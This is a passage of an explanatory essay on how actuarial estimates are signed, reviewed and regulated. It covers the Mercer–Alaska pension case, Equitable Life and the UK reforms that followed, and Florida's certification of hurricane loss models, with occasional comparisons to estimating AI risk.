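The largest known case of this kind involved pensions, where the NAIC's rules on signed opinions don't apply. Mercer, a consulting firm owned by Marsh & McLennan, was the actuary for Alaska's two main public pension funds from the 1970s until 2006. One covered teachers, and the second covered most other public employees. Mercer estimated what the funds owed and how much employers needed to contribute.

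Unlike most public pension plans, Alaska's set money aside in advance for retirees' health care, so Mercer also had to estimate the cost of care per person. It used a lower figure for people over 65 because Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, would cover part of their costs. The best public account of what went wrong is a *New York Times* article by Morgenson, reproduced in Pension Pulse's *Mercer's Little Alaska Problem?* (2009). According to the state's lawsuit, in 2002 someone at Mercer entered a figure for the younger group that was $213 too low, which reduced one fund's estimated liabilities by 10%.

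A Mercer actuary noticed the error before the firm presented its results and, along with a colleague, told a supervisor. The lawsuit alleged that executives decided not to tell the client. One actuary on the account testified that the firm was afraid of losing the contract. Mercer used an artificially low figure again in 2003, and an actuary said in a deposition that correcting the earlier mistake would have been "difficult to explain".

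The state also alleged that Mercer had left out some salary increases and survivors' benefits, and had checked its health cost assumptions against real data only every five years. PropertyCasualty360's *Alaska Retirement Plan Sues MMC Unit for $1.8B* (2007) reports another allegation, that a coding error overstated how much Medicare would pay. Milliman, another actuarial firm, found "major errors" when it audited Mercer's work in 2002. The state said that an internal reviewer at Mercer agreed with Milliman, and that Mercer kept this review secret from the pension board.

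Mercer initially stood by its work. It blamed the shortfall on medical costs, weak markets, and employees who retired earlier and lived longer, and said it had advised the state in 2002 to increase contributions significantly. It later admitted the error and its failure to disclose it, which it called "a mistake in judgment", but still denied that the error had cost the funds anything.

One argument was that an Alaskan regulation limited how fast employers' contribution rates could rise, and Mercer's recommended rate was already far above the limit. If the limit held next year's rate to 12% of pay, for example, employers would pay 12% whether Mercer recommended 20% or 24%. This argument is good for a single year but weaker over several, because the rate might have had to keep rising for longer, and a bigger shortfall might have persuaded the state to change the limit.

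Mercer also argued that an actuary's estimate has no effect on the pensions a plan owes. Compass Lexecon's *State of Alaska v. Mercer* reports that the firm's economist rebutted this and estimated substantial damages, though the pension board's lawyers had hired him. Late contributions miss investment returns, but the employers had the use of the money in the meantime, so the funds lost more than the public did.

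No court decided these questions. PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Denies Mercer's Request to Dismiss Alaska Suit* (2009) reports that the judge set a trial for the following July. On 11 June 2010, about a month before the scheduled trial, Mercer and its parent agreed to pay $500 million. The Alaska Department of Law's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual Release* (2010) states that nobody admitted liability or wrongdoing.

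The state first claimed $1.8 billion and later raised this to $2.8 billion, so the settlement was about 18% of the final claim. The Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Retirement Management Board Settles Lawsuit Against Former Pension Actuary* (2010) gives about $403 million as the amount left after legal costs, so those costs were roughly $97 million. Kiely (2014), in *Alaska's Pension Fight*, found that $359 million went to the public employees' fund and $44 million to the teachers', which also totals $403 million. The funds therefore received about 14 cents for each dollar claimed.

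Alaska alleged that the 2002 report understated the plans' liabilities by up to $1 billion. The $2.8 billion was the total in required contributions that Mercer had allegedly failed to report. Alaska never blamed Mercer for the whole shortfall. Its original claim was for about a fifth of the $8.4 billion in unfunded liabilities that the plans had when it sued.

Mercer had earned about $2.5 million from the funds between June 1999 and April 2006, so the settlement was 200 times its fees for those years. The companies and their insurers paid it, with insurance covering $100 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Alaska Settles with Former Actuary*. The agreement released Mercer's employees from any further claims by the state, including the people who had allegedly decided to keep quiet. The suit may have deterred firms more than individuals. While it was pending, actuarial firms reportedly could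 not buy insurance against similar claims.

Under the NAIC's rules, an insurer's actuary who discovers a wrong input must normally report it within days. But the rule excludes errors in assumptions, and Mercer's figure was an assumption that somebody had apparently entered incorrectly. A firm that wanted to stay silent could argue that the exclusion covered it.

Calculation errors still lead to lawsuits. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a unit of Aon agreed to pay $15 million over claims that such errors and bad investment advice had cost Pennsylvania teachers money. The unit was advising the pension fund, not signing an opinion as an actuary.

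### Whether signing makes reserves more accurate

Unlike most estimates of catastrophic risk, reserves eventually meet the facts. Suppose the insurer carried $92 million at the end of 2025. By the end of 2030 it has paid $80 million on those claims and expects to pay another $20 million. In millions of dollars, the original reserve was too low by

$$80 + 20 - 92 = 8$$

Regulators use this kind of comparison to look for persistent errors. If the estimated cost of old claims has grown by more than 5% of the insurer's surplus in at least three of the last five years, the actuary's confidential summary has to describe the main causes. For an insurer with a steady surplus of $50 million, that means growth of more than $2.5 million in each of those years. One such year could be bad luck, but three in five suggest that the estimates tend to be too low. The test only detects underestimates, so an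 insurer that always sets aside too much wouldn't trigger it.

These checks can show that an insurer's reserves were wrong, but not whether the signed opinion improved them. Nearly all insurers must file an opinion. The exempt ones are mostly tiny, in financial difficulty or in unusual lines of business, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of signing.

A 2001 study of American property and casualty insurers by Gaver and Paterson compared different kinds of signer. Financially weak insurers tended to set their reserves too low, but this tendency essentially disappeared when the insurer's auditor and actuary both came from the six largest accounting firms. This is encouraging, because weak insurers have the strongest motive to underestimate. However, the result doesn't separate the actuary's effect from the auditor's, and a weak insurer that hires prestigious firms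 may have been more honest to begin with. The study suggests that who signs can matter, but it doesn't show that the legal requirement to sign improves accuracy.

The Alaska case is a reason for caution. Mercer's disputed 2002 valuation carried an actuarial certification, yet the errors evidently still reached the client. Milliman's audit found serious problems that October, but a second opinion is useful only if someone acts on it, and Alaska kept Mercer as its actuary until 2006.

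Alaska law requires a second member of the American Academy of Actuaries to review and certify the results of the primary actuary's assumptions before the pension board receives them, according to a tender notice on BidNet Direct. An agenda for the Alaska Retirement Management Board (2025) lists one firm presenting its preliminary valuations, followed immediately by another firm presenting its review of them.

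## Equitable Life and the British rules that followed

In the 1990s, every British life insurer had to have an appointed actuary, who certified how much the company owed its policyholders and was supposed to alert the regulator to serious problems. Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer (one owned by its policyholders), nearly collapsed even though it had a qualified actuary in this role. Penrose's *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004) is the official account.

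### How the guarantee worked

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Equitable sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate. An annuity is an income for life that someone buys with a lump sum, and the rate is the yearly income per pound. At 10%, £100,000 buys £10,000 a year. Insurers offer lower rates when interest rates fall, because the lump sum earns less, and when people live longer, because insurers must pay the income for more years. Someone with a guarantee could take the promised rate at retirement even if the current rate was lower.

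Policyholders' savings also grew through bonuses. Equitable couldn't take back a regular bonus once it had declared one. From 1973 it also set aside a final bonus, which it didn't guarantee.

The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* reproduces an example that Christopher Headdon, then the appointed actuary, gave the non-executive directors in 1998. A policyholder retires with £80,000 in guaranteed savings, a £20,000 final bonus, and a guaranteed rate of 10%. If the current rate is 9%, the full £100,000 buys £9,000 a year. If the policyholder insists on the guaranteed 10%, Equitable cuts the final bonus to £10,000, so the remaining £90,000 also buys £9,000 a year and the policyholder gains nothing from the guarantee.

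In general, if *F* is the full fund, *G* the guaranteed part, *c* the current rate and *g* the guaranteed rate, Equitable paid a yearly income of

$$\max(F \times c,\; G \times g)$$

Policyholders with guarantees thought they should get *F* × *g* whenever *g* was higher than *c*. The gap between the two widened as rates fell:

| Current rate | Income Equitable paid | Income at 10% on the full fund | Lump sum needed to provide that income |
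|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 9% | £9,000 | £10,000 | £111,111 |
| 8% | £8,000 | £10,000 | £125,000 |
| 7.5% | £8,000 | £10,000 | £133,333 |

For most of the period, current rates were well above the guaranteed ones, so the guarantee cost nothing. Current rates fell below the guaranteed rates briefly in late 1993 and again from 1995. By September 1998, the guaranteed rates in policies issued between 1975 and 1988 were about 25% higher than Equitable's current rates, as in the 8% row. The guarantees also covered new contributions to old policies and retirement at any age from 60 to 75, so Equitable had little control over how much it had promised.

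Headdon argued that the £100,000 was already the full value of what the policyholder had paid in. Anyone who got more would be taking it from other policyholders, since a mutual has no shareholders to bear the cost. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it doesn't show what the contracts promised. As a colleague had pointed out that April, Equitable had applied the guaranteed rate to the full fund in its past illustrations.

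### The court case and the closure

In September 1998 Headdon told directors that paying the guaranteed rate on full funds could cost up to about £1.5 billion. He planned to set aside only about £100 million, the likely cost if Equitable's existing approach survived. But even a one in ten chance of a court rejecting that approach would by itself have an expected cost of £150 million.

The executives sought legal advice. They also concluded that paying in full was untenable because it would damage Equitable's solvency. That was a good reason to fear losing in court, but it did not affect whether Equitable would lose.

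The test case involved a policyholder named Alan Hyman. On 20 July 2000, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that paying different final bonuses in this way was unlawful. The ruling shifted money from policyholders without guarantees to those with them and forced the board to look for a buyer for the business. Equitable announced on 8 December 2000 that it would stop writing new business, according to the Financial Services Authority, which by then supervised insurers. Equitable cut the value of policies in July 2001.

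The ruling doesn't fully explain the collapse, because £1.5 billion was less than 5% of Equitable's £32 billion in funds. Ruth Kelly, a Treasury minister, quoted the inquiry's main findings to Parliament (Hansard, 2004). For years, Equitable had declared bonuses that its assets couldn't support. Penrose calculated that by the end of 2000, policyholders who had already left had taken £1.8 billion more than their fair share, and that liabilities exceeded assets. Equitable's new management disputed that this was why it had to cut policy values.

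### An actuary who was also the chief executive

Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982 and was also its chief executive from 1991 to 1997. A chief executive has an incentive to pay generous bonuses, because they attract customers. The appointed actuary is supposed to warn the board and the regulator if the company can't afford them, so for those six years Ranson would have had to warn them about his own decisions.

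Penrose found that Ranson hadn't told the board about the risks in the bonus policy, and that some directors may not have understood the guarantees at all before the autumn of 1997. The non-executive directors depended so heavily on Ranson that they had almost no influence over actuarial matters. Equitable didn't disclose the bonus policy to policyholders until 1996, and then did so confusingly.

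The regulators also relied on Ranson as appointed actuary. Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact* reports the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's conclusion that they should not have approved his appointment as chief executive in June 1991 without making him give up the actuarial role. The Ombudsman found that by letting him keep both jobs, they destroyed their own ability to rely on the appointed actuary.

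The regulators also had poor information. Penrose called Equitable's regulatory returns "opaque and uncommunicative". Equitable had a reinsurance contract under which another company would pay some of its claims. Headdon wrote a side letter recording that the contract would be cancelled if Equitable claimed more than £100 million. The regulator didn't know about the letter and gave the contract more credit than it otherwise would have. Penrose declined to judge the letter's purpose or legal effect.

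Some people inside the company objected. In November 1993 Andrew Soundy, an actuary on the staff, wrote to Ranson that people might think the approach to guarantees was underhand, and he later suggested keeping the cost of the guarantees within the group of policies that had them. He then met Ranson and Headdon, both more senior, but did not persuade them. When the issue became public in 1998, Headdon made clear that actuarial staff should support the policy without question.

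People disagree about how much blame the regulators deserve. Penrose thought that the regulatory system had failed policyholders but called its failures "secondary factors". Kelly emphasised that they were secondary when she explained why the government wouldn't pay compensation, so she had an interest in that reading. The Ombudsman was harsher in 2008, calling the regulators of the time "passive, reactive, and complacent". Penrose warned that his findings relied on hindsight, and he left it to the courts and professional bodies to decide whether anyone had breached a duty.

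### What the Morris Review changed

Penrose's criticisms went beyond one company, so the government asked Sir Derek Morris to examine the whole profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) lists Penrose's criticisms. The appointed actuary's calculation of liabilities was outside the audit, and nobody had to peer review it. The profession's guidance depended on consensus, so it tended towards the minimum that everyone would accept. A professional conduct rule had stopped actuaries from criticising a fellow appointed actuary.

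Morris concluded that self-regulation had not protected the public, though he had no reason to doubt that the overwhelming majority of actuaries were dedicated and skilled. Professional standards were weak or ambiguous, commercial interests seemed to influence them, and nobody actively monitored whether actuaries complied. Customers couldn't make up for this, because many didn't understand the advice well enough to challenge it. They often wanted certainty about the future, which actuaries often appeared to provide.

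He considered three options. Continued self-regulation was unlikely to restore public confidence. Oversight by the existing insurance and pensions regulators might put standards into legislation, where they would be slow to change, and would miss actuaries who worked in other fields. A new statutory regulator just for actuaries seemed too expensive for about 4,500 practising members. That objection would apply even more strongly to the few people who estimate catastrophic AI risk.

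Morris therefore recommended that the profession keep regulating itself, but under the oversight of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), an outside body that already oversaw accountants. The FRC would set technical standards through a new board, and the profession would continue to set ethical ones. The two professional bodies, writing jointly as The Actuarial Profession, had already said they could support this. Accountancy Age's *Accounting watchdog to oversee actuaries* reports that the FRC took on the role, and by December 2006 the FRC's Professional Oversight Board (2006) was reporting on how the recommendations were being carried out.

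The Financial Services Authority had meanwhile dealt with the other weakness. In December 2004 it abolished the appointed actuary role in life insurance and required life insurers' auditors to take advice from a separate "reviewing actuary".

### What TAS 100 requires

The FRC's main rulebook is Technical Actuarial Standard 100. The current version, *TAS 100* (2023), applies to all technical work that members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body, do for UK operations. It aims to let people who use actuarial work rely on it heavily, partly by having actuaries tell them how uncertain the work is.

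The standard has mandatory principles, which use "must", and more detailed expectations, which use "should". Actuaries who depart from an expectation in a way that matters have to show how they still satisfied the principle. Material work must include a statement that it complies with the standard, and the person relying on the work can ask for the evidence.

Several of the rules would have been awkward for Equitable:

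- **Judgement.** Actuaries must justify their important judgements and consider credible alternatives. They should report the alternatives they considered and how much the result depends on each judgement. Headdon's reserve depended on a legal judgement, and the two possible answers were £100 million and £1.5 billion.
- **Decisions that last.** If a judgement supports a long-term decision, the actuary must highlight what would require someone to revisit it. For a rate guaranteed in 1975, one answer was a large fall in interest rates.
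- **Data.** Actuaries must identify any material bias, and should consider whether extreme events are over- or under-represented. Years of high interest rates are poor evidence about what a guarantee will cost when they fall.
- **Assumptions.** Actuaries must consider whether the assumptions are appropriate in aggregate, and should check for adjustments made "to reflect a desired outcome". An actuary who shaded three assumptions down by 20% to help a product launch would have trouble here.
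- **Models.** Actuaries must understand the models they use and the models' limitations, and should consider whether the models take enough account of extreme events. A model's inputs and outputs can be qualitative.
- **Communication.** Actuaries should define terms such as "best estimate", and if they learn that a user has misunderstood their work, they must correct the misunderstanding.

TAS 100 also says that actuaries should take account of relevant legal opinions, including those on existing practices for exercising discretion. Equitable's treatment of final bonuses was such a practice. Its solicitors had given some tentative warnings about its reading of the policies, which Headdon's presentation to directors simply recorded.

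Many of the "musts" only require an actuary to consider something. For example, an actuary must consider alternatives but can reject them all. A determined chief executive could break these rules too, and Penrose accepted that no regulator can guarantee protection against concealment. The rules help more when an actuary is honest but under pressure, because they provide a written reason to refuse.

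### When another person has to check the work

The actuarial profession wrote its own standard for the review of actuaries' work. The IFoA's *APS X2* applies to all actuarial work by its members, in any country. Members must consider whether someone else should review their work, and should have it reviewed as far as this is "appropriate and proportionate". They must also give particular thought to whether the review should be independent, and should make it independent where that meets the same test. *APS X2* doesn't list jobs that always need a review.

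The relevant circumstances include how difficult the work is, how much judgement it needs, how likely errors are, what the consequences could be, and whether a review would help public confidence. Nearly all of these would favour an independent review of a disputed £1.5 billion liability at a company with hundreds of thousands of worried savers, but few would favour one for a routine update of a small table.

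An independent reviewer is someone who isn't otherwise involved in the work and has enough experience to have taken responsibility for it. The reviewer must be objective and appear objective to others. The review should happen early enough to influence the conclusions.

The profession's guidance, IFoA's *Review of Actuarial Work* (2026), allows the reviewer to work for the same organisation as the person whose work is reviewed, and the reviewer doesn't have to be an actuary. Existing checks can count as a review, and the cost of a review can be a reason not to have one. In one case study, a consultant working alone worries that paying a reviewer would take too much of his fee. He could ask the client to pay, or let the client's own actuaries review the work if the method is conventional. If he can't find a suitable reviewer, he should reconsider whether to take the job.

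I would be uneasy about using an internal reviewer for something as important as Equitable's guarantees. A colleague on another team may have had no part in the calculation but still depend on the same chief executive for promotion. The guidance does warn that differences in seniority can stop people from speaking up, as the meeting between Soundy and his two superiors illustrates.

In another case study, a finance director wants to use generative AI to check data and set assumptions, and says people can stop reviewing these steps because the tool "can be trusted" after testing. Under the guidance, the output is actuarial work and the actuary remains responsible for it, so she still has to decide whether a person should review it.

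The British duties are firmer than the American ones on several points:

| Step | American standards | British standards |
|---|---|---|
| Review by another person | "May consider" | Must consider it, should do it where proportionate, and must be able to justify the choice |
| Documentation | "Should consider" | Must document judgements, data, assumptions and models |
| Showing how much the result depends on key judgements | No specific duty in ASOP 56 | Should do so |
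| Explaining a change from the last result | Applies to "the same actuary" | Should do so, whoever produced the last result |

Unlike an American actuary working under ASOP 56, a British actuary who skips a review must be able to justify the decision, and failure to comply can lead to a finding of misconduct. But the actuary only has to give the justification if someone reasonably asks for it, and APS X2 doesn't explicitly require a written record of the decision.

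This makes compliance hard to check. In another case study, the founders of a small consultancy look at a recent file on a complicated job and can't tell whether anyone reviewed it, because their review policy didn't require a note in the file.

Evidence on how well actuaries comply is thin. Morris wanted the FRC to confirm within two or three years that someone was monitoring compliance and independently scrutinising actuarial advice. The clearest finding comes from the IFoA's own study in 2017 and 2018. IFoA's *Work review* reports that the study found members understood APS X2 and were applying it appropriately. IFoA (2019) spoke to a range of members, including the actuaries who advise pension trustees. But it was assessing its own standard, and interviews with members are weaker evidence than an inspection of their files.

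### Recent changes

The rules have changed little since the start of 2025. The profession consulted on APS X2 between June and October 2025, and IFoA's *Revised APS X2 published* (2025) describes the amendments as minor. They took effect on 30 January 2026, and the new guidance followed in May.

TAS 100 hasn't changed since July 2023, according to the FRC's *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)*. The FRC has added guidance, including its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2025) on applying the standards in proportion to the work, which it calls "persuasive not prescriptive". It has also updated the narrower standards that accompany TAS 100. A new version of its insurance standard, *TAS 200*, took effect in January 2025. The revised pensions standard followed in November, according to Pensions Age's *FRC shares updated technical actuarial standard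 for pensions*.

### Whether outsiders should write the rules

Many actuaries would prefer the FRC to do less. Responding to the FRC's plans for TAS 100, IFoA (2022) raised "fundamental concerns" about the FRC having a general standard at all. It wanted the FRC to write rules only for particular kinds of work and leave the general ones to the profession. In Actuarial Post's *Reply to consultation on Technical Actuarial Standard 100*, pension advisers said they thought the old version had succeeded because it was short and relied on judgement, and they were very concerned that the FRC was moving away from this.

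Outsiders may know less about the work and so write rules that are too detailed or don't fit unusual cases, then take too long to fix them. Morris rejected putting standards into legislation partly because of a similar concern.

The British experience is fairly reassuring about speed. The FRC was consulting on the current TAS 100 by July 2022, published it in March 2023, and brought it into force that July. The American revision of ASOP 41 reached its first public draft at about the same time and apparently still isn't finished. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a profession isn't necessarily faster at writing its own rules than an outside regulator.

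A better objection is that setting standards takes expertise. Morris answered this by keeping actuaries involved in the work but taking the final decision away from them. Penrose's account supports this, because experts wrote the old guidance, yet it left too much to individual actuaries and gave little help on what policyholders could reasonably expect. The profession's own rule on review is also still less strict than much of TAS 100, although review may be harder to prescribe than documentation.

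The FRC's authority over actuaries still depends on an agreement with the profession. The government had proposed putting that authority into law, but *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it has decided against this. *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (Stapleton, 2026) describes the continuing arrangement as voluntary and contractual. The Treasury says that high-quality actuarial work overseen by the FRC will continue to support public trust in insurance and pensions. In the blog post *HMT gives actuaries ten out of ten*, pensions commentator Tapper (2026) calls this worryingly complacent. He thinks companies are making important decisions about private pension schemes without a proper actuarial analysis of who wins and who loses.

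## Certified hurricane loss models in Florida

The American and British rules mostly govern who may sign an estimate and what that person must disclose. Since the mid-1990s, a Florida state commission has also examined the computer models that insurers use to predict hurricane losses. This is the actuarial case closest to AI, because the disasters are rare, there is little data, and the regulator has to rely on the results even though private firms keep their models' workings secret.

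### Why past claims misled insurers

Insurers once priced catastrophe risk mostly from their own records. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2024), the most common method was to multiply the ordinary losses an insurer expected by the ratio of catastrophe losses to ordinary losses over a long past period.

Suppose an insurer expects $100 million of ordinary claims next year, and its catastrophe claims over the past 30 years came to 5% of its ordinary ones. It would add $5 million for catastrophes. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a hurricane that would cost it $1 billion. This adds $10 million a year to its true average cost, but the chance that 30 years of records contain no such storm is

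$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

So about three times in four, the insurer would leave out the $10 million. If the records contained one such storm, the insurer would count it as $33 million a year, more than three times the correct amount.

Florida has also changed since the older records were made. A storm that crossed farmland in 1950 might hit 20,000 houses today, and those houses would cost more to repair than houses did then.

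Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992, cost insurers about $15.5 billion and bankrupted several of them. Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California persuaded actuaries that they could not rely on past claims alone. Florida created its commission on hurricane loss models in 1995.

### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

The historical record of hurricanes is short, so a catastrophe model simulates many thousands of years of storms. It draws each storm's features, such as central pressure, size and forward speed, from probability distributions that the modellers base largely on past storms.

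The model then calculates the wind speed at each insured building. Wind is slower near the ground, so the modellers multiply the wind speed higher up by a conversion factor. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) includes a test exercise in which this factor ranges from 0.8 to 0.95 where the storm is strongest. A 150 mph wind higher up would then be between 120 mph (Category 3) and 142.5 mph (Category 4) near the ground.

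The model next estimates the damage, which depends on the house's construction. The Commission's sample buildings include a weak wooden house from 1980 with unprotected windows and a strong one from 2007 with straps anchoring its roof to the walls. Finally, the model applies the insurance terms. If the storm destroys 15% of a $100,000 house and the policy has a $2,000 deductible, the insurer pays $13,000.

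The model adds up these payments for each simulated year. If the total in year *i* is *L<sub>i</sub>* and there are *N* years, the average annual loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

Insurers use this average to set prices. To see whether they could survive a terrible year, they rank the simulated years by total loss, from largest to smallest. Out of 50,000 simulated years, the 500th largest annual loss is the "100-year loss", which the insurer has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year.

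Simulating more years makes these results less noisy. The Commission requires the standard error from simulation to be below 2.5% of the estimated loss cost, and a firm can meet this by simulating enough years. But if the modellers have assumed 30% too few hurricanes, the estimate will still be too low after a million simulated years.

### What the Commission decides

The legislature created the Commission to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" over these models. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), an insurer that files home insurance prices with the state must use methods or models the Commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them. The Office of Insurance Regulation still makes the final decision on prices.

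An insurer therefore can't take an accepted model and cut its predicted losses by 20%. But it can choose among the accepted models, so it might choose the one that supports the price it wants. Insurance Journal reports that a 2023 law also lets insurers average the results of several models.

The state has a partial defence against this kind of shopping. The regulator funds a public model at Florida International University. According to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, the regulator may use the model to review insurers' filings if it passes the same review as the private models. Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model Version 8.3* (2025) describes the regulator as the model's main client.

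The Commission has twelve members, including the state's insurance consumer advocate, three actuaries, the emergency management director, a structural engineer, and professors of statistics, meteorology, computing and insurance finance. They serve without pay, and the law protects them from lawsuits over their work.

The Commission must revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, much more often than the Actuarial Standards Board usually revises its own. It adopted the current 38 standards on 28 October 2025. They fall into six groups: general matters, meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial calculations and computing. Two of the three new standards concern AI. Firms must document how they use AI to build their models, including the training procedures and how they measure effectiveness, and must follow separate rules for software that AI helps to write.

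Firms had until early November 2026 to submit models under this set of standards. The Commission plans to vote on them between May and July 2027, so insurers are still using models it accepted under the 2023 standards.

### How reviewers see a secret model

Modelling firms were unwilling to reveal trade secrets at public meetings, which competitors could attend, so the Commission sends a "Professional Team" of outside experts to the firm. In late 2025 the team had eleven members: three meteorologists and two specialists each in statistics, building damage, actuarial science and computing. State staff choose them partly because they have no conflicts of interest.

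The team sends its questions in advance. On site, it can inspect the data and code, and it supervises live runs of the model. The Commission wants live runs because a firm could otherwise recalibrate its model just to produce the desired results.

Detailed rules protect the firm's trade secrets. The firm checks the reviewers' notebooks and removes any page that contains one. Staff keep these pages in a sealed envelope and open it only at a closed meeting of the Commission. At the end of the visit, the reviewers attest that they have deleted the secret files from their computers and emptied the recycle bin.

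These visits usually take a few days. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Karen Clark & Company covers a visit from 3 to 6 February 2025. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk's model describes four days at the firm in March and a further review on 3 April. An external peer reviewer took part on Verisk's side. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the public model covers a visit from 27 to 29 May. Each report must summarise the significant changes to the model and confirm that the firm has corrected any deficiencies the Commission identified.

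The team reports whether the model complies with each standard and notes any disagreement among its members. It isn't supposed to give an opinion on whether the model is appropriate. The Commission decides that, discussing trade secrets in a closed, recorded meeting and then voting in public. A model must meet every standard to be accepted. The firm can appeal a rejection within 30 days.

If the firm discovers after the vote that its clients are using a version of the model other than the accepted one, it must tell the Commission without delay, explain the cause, and say how it will prevent a repeat. The discrepancy falls in the most serious category if it changes the predicted loss for any ZIP code by more than 1%.

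### Who certifies each part

The Commission requires named experts to certify the parts of the submission in their own disciplines, because no one person is likely to understand both a hurricane's wind field and how a roof is nailed down.

| Form | What the expert certifies | Background the standards require |
|---|---|---|
| G-1 | General standards | One of the five disciplines below |
| G-2 | Meteorology | Advanced degree in a relevant subject |
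| G-3 | Statistics | Advanced degree or equivalent experience |
| G-4 | Building damage | Current Florida engineering licence |
| G-5 | Actuarial calculations | Associate or Fellow of one of two actuarial societies |
| G-6 | Computing | Advanced degree, or equivalent experience and certifications |
| G-7 | Editing | Experience reviewing technical documents |

On each of the first six forms, the signer states that the model meets the group of standards the form covers and that the related disclosures are accurate, unbiased and complete. They also state that they followed their profession's standards and code of ethics, and that nobody influenced them to bias their opinion. They must sign again whenever the firm changes the model or revises its submission.

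Splitting the work this way could leave nobody responsible for the final loss estimate. Form G-1 helps prevent this. The first general standard requires the whole model to project "accurate and reliable" losses, so whoever signs the form vouches for the result as well as for one component.

The engineer who signs could lose a licence, and the actuary could face the disciplinary process that applies to any other actuarial work. A statistician or computer scientist who signs promises to follow a professional code but has no comparable licence to lose. Most people who estimate risks at an AI company would be in much the same position as the statistician or computer scientist.

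The signers can also be the firm's own employees. Firms have to disclose any independent peer reviews of their models, including unresolved issues and any continuing relationship with the reviewers, but they do not have to commission such reviews.

### How far the models disagree

Models that pass the same review can still produce very different loss estimates. Dusseau (2026) cites a 2017 comparison by Weinkle and Pielke of five hurricane models submitted to the Commission. The 95% confidence band for the 100-year hurricane loss ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. The models' best estimates would have been closer together, but an insurer responsible for 2% of the losses would have to plan for between $660 million and $3.84 billion when deciding how much capital it needs.

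Accepted models can also change a lot from one version to the next. In 2011 the Commission accepted a new model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's. Insurers had generally thought that coastal property was more likely to be damaged than inland property, and most private companies had retreated from the coast. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the controversial new model was changing those assumptions. The Commission had accepted RMS models under every set of standards since 1997, so it had found both the old and the new risk estimates acceptable. That is defensible if the science improved in between, but an insurer could have followed an accepted model for years and still put its policies in the wrong places.

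Some users look at several models because the models disagree. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2025) presents results from four vendors' models, with a warning that this kind of modelling is "inherently subjective and imprecise".

It is hard to compare the models with real storms. In the best-known early success, Applied Insurance Research, now part of Verisk, estimated within hours of Andrew's landfall that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, not far below the final $15.5 billion. Because that estimate started from a hurricane that had already happened, it tested the model's treatment of wind, damage and insurance, but not its estimate of how often such a storm would strike.

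The Commission's test has the same limitation. A model must reproduce past losses without bias, using claims from at least three insurers, including Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The comparisons must include Hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), as well as Helene and Milton (2024) where data are available. For each storm, the firm compares its modelled losses with the actual ones, broken down by features such as construction type or county.

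The standard doesn't set a maximum error for any storm, although the Commission does limit simulation noise, which is much easier to fix. Firms also use the historical storm record both to calibrate their models and to validate them, so a good match may partly reflect the calibration. The Commission requires firms to disclose which years of data they used for each purpose, which helps readers judge how independent the test was.

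Firms have to publish some of these comparisons, but they can keep the one for Citizens secret. Dusseau notes that little information about the validation of catastrophe models is public.

### Whether acceptance shows accuracy

One criticism is that the process certifies form more than accuracy. The law doesn't define "accurate", so the Commission takes it to mean that a model meets the standards the Commission adopted to ensure scientifically acceptable projections. This definition gives the criticism some support, because calling an accepted model accurate is then close to saying that the Commission accepted it.

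Some requirements are about form. Maps that show a change must use grey for zero, and firms must bring eighteen double-sided colour copies of their slides to the meeting. Breaking the formatting rules for a submission counts as a deficiency, and a firm that doesn't correct its deficiencies in time loses its place in the review.

Rejections also seem to be uncommon. Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025) reports that every model in the latest round passed, and Cotality (2025) announced its twentieth consecutive certification. A high pass rate makes acceptance a poor way to tell a good model from a mediocre one, though it doesn't prove the standards are lax, since firms can correct mistakes during the review or withdraw before the vote.

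The Commission has also been short of experts. A letter from the Commission (2025), dated a week after the news that all six models had passed, lists its seats for statistics, meteorology and insurance finance as vacant. By November five of the twelve seats were empty, and since a quorum is seven, the Commission could do official business only if every remaining member took part. The visiting team still included meteorologists and statisticians, but the voting members had to rely heavily on them.

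Nobody can check a 100-year loss directly, so a regulator has to judge the parts of the model that it can test. The Commission says that a model can't be expected to match known facts exactly, and that its own findings depend on the data and science currently available. Its standards go well beyond paperwork, and reviewers can find a coding error or an indefensible assumption about roofs whether or not a major hurricane strikes that year.

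In another exercise, firms run hypothetical storms of Categories 1, 3 and 5, with 100 combinations of inputs for each, and report which inputs affect the losses most and which contribute most to the uncertainty. This exercise goes further than ASOP 56. It is currently required only of new firms and those that have changed the wind calculation in ways that might matter, but the 2027 standards will require it of every firm.

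The criticism is right about the final number but too harsh about the review process. Acceptance is good evidence that a model does what its makers say and that specialists have examined each part, but weak evidence that its 100-year loss is right, because accepted models produce different estimates. Before 1995, Florida regulators had no standing panel that could examine the workings of a secret model.

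### What the actuary still has to do

An actuary who uses an accepted model is still responsible for using it sensibly. ASOP 56 lets the actuary consider a certification like Florida's when deciding how much to rely on experts. Two narrower standards deal with catastrophes.

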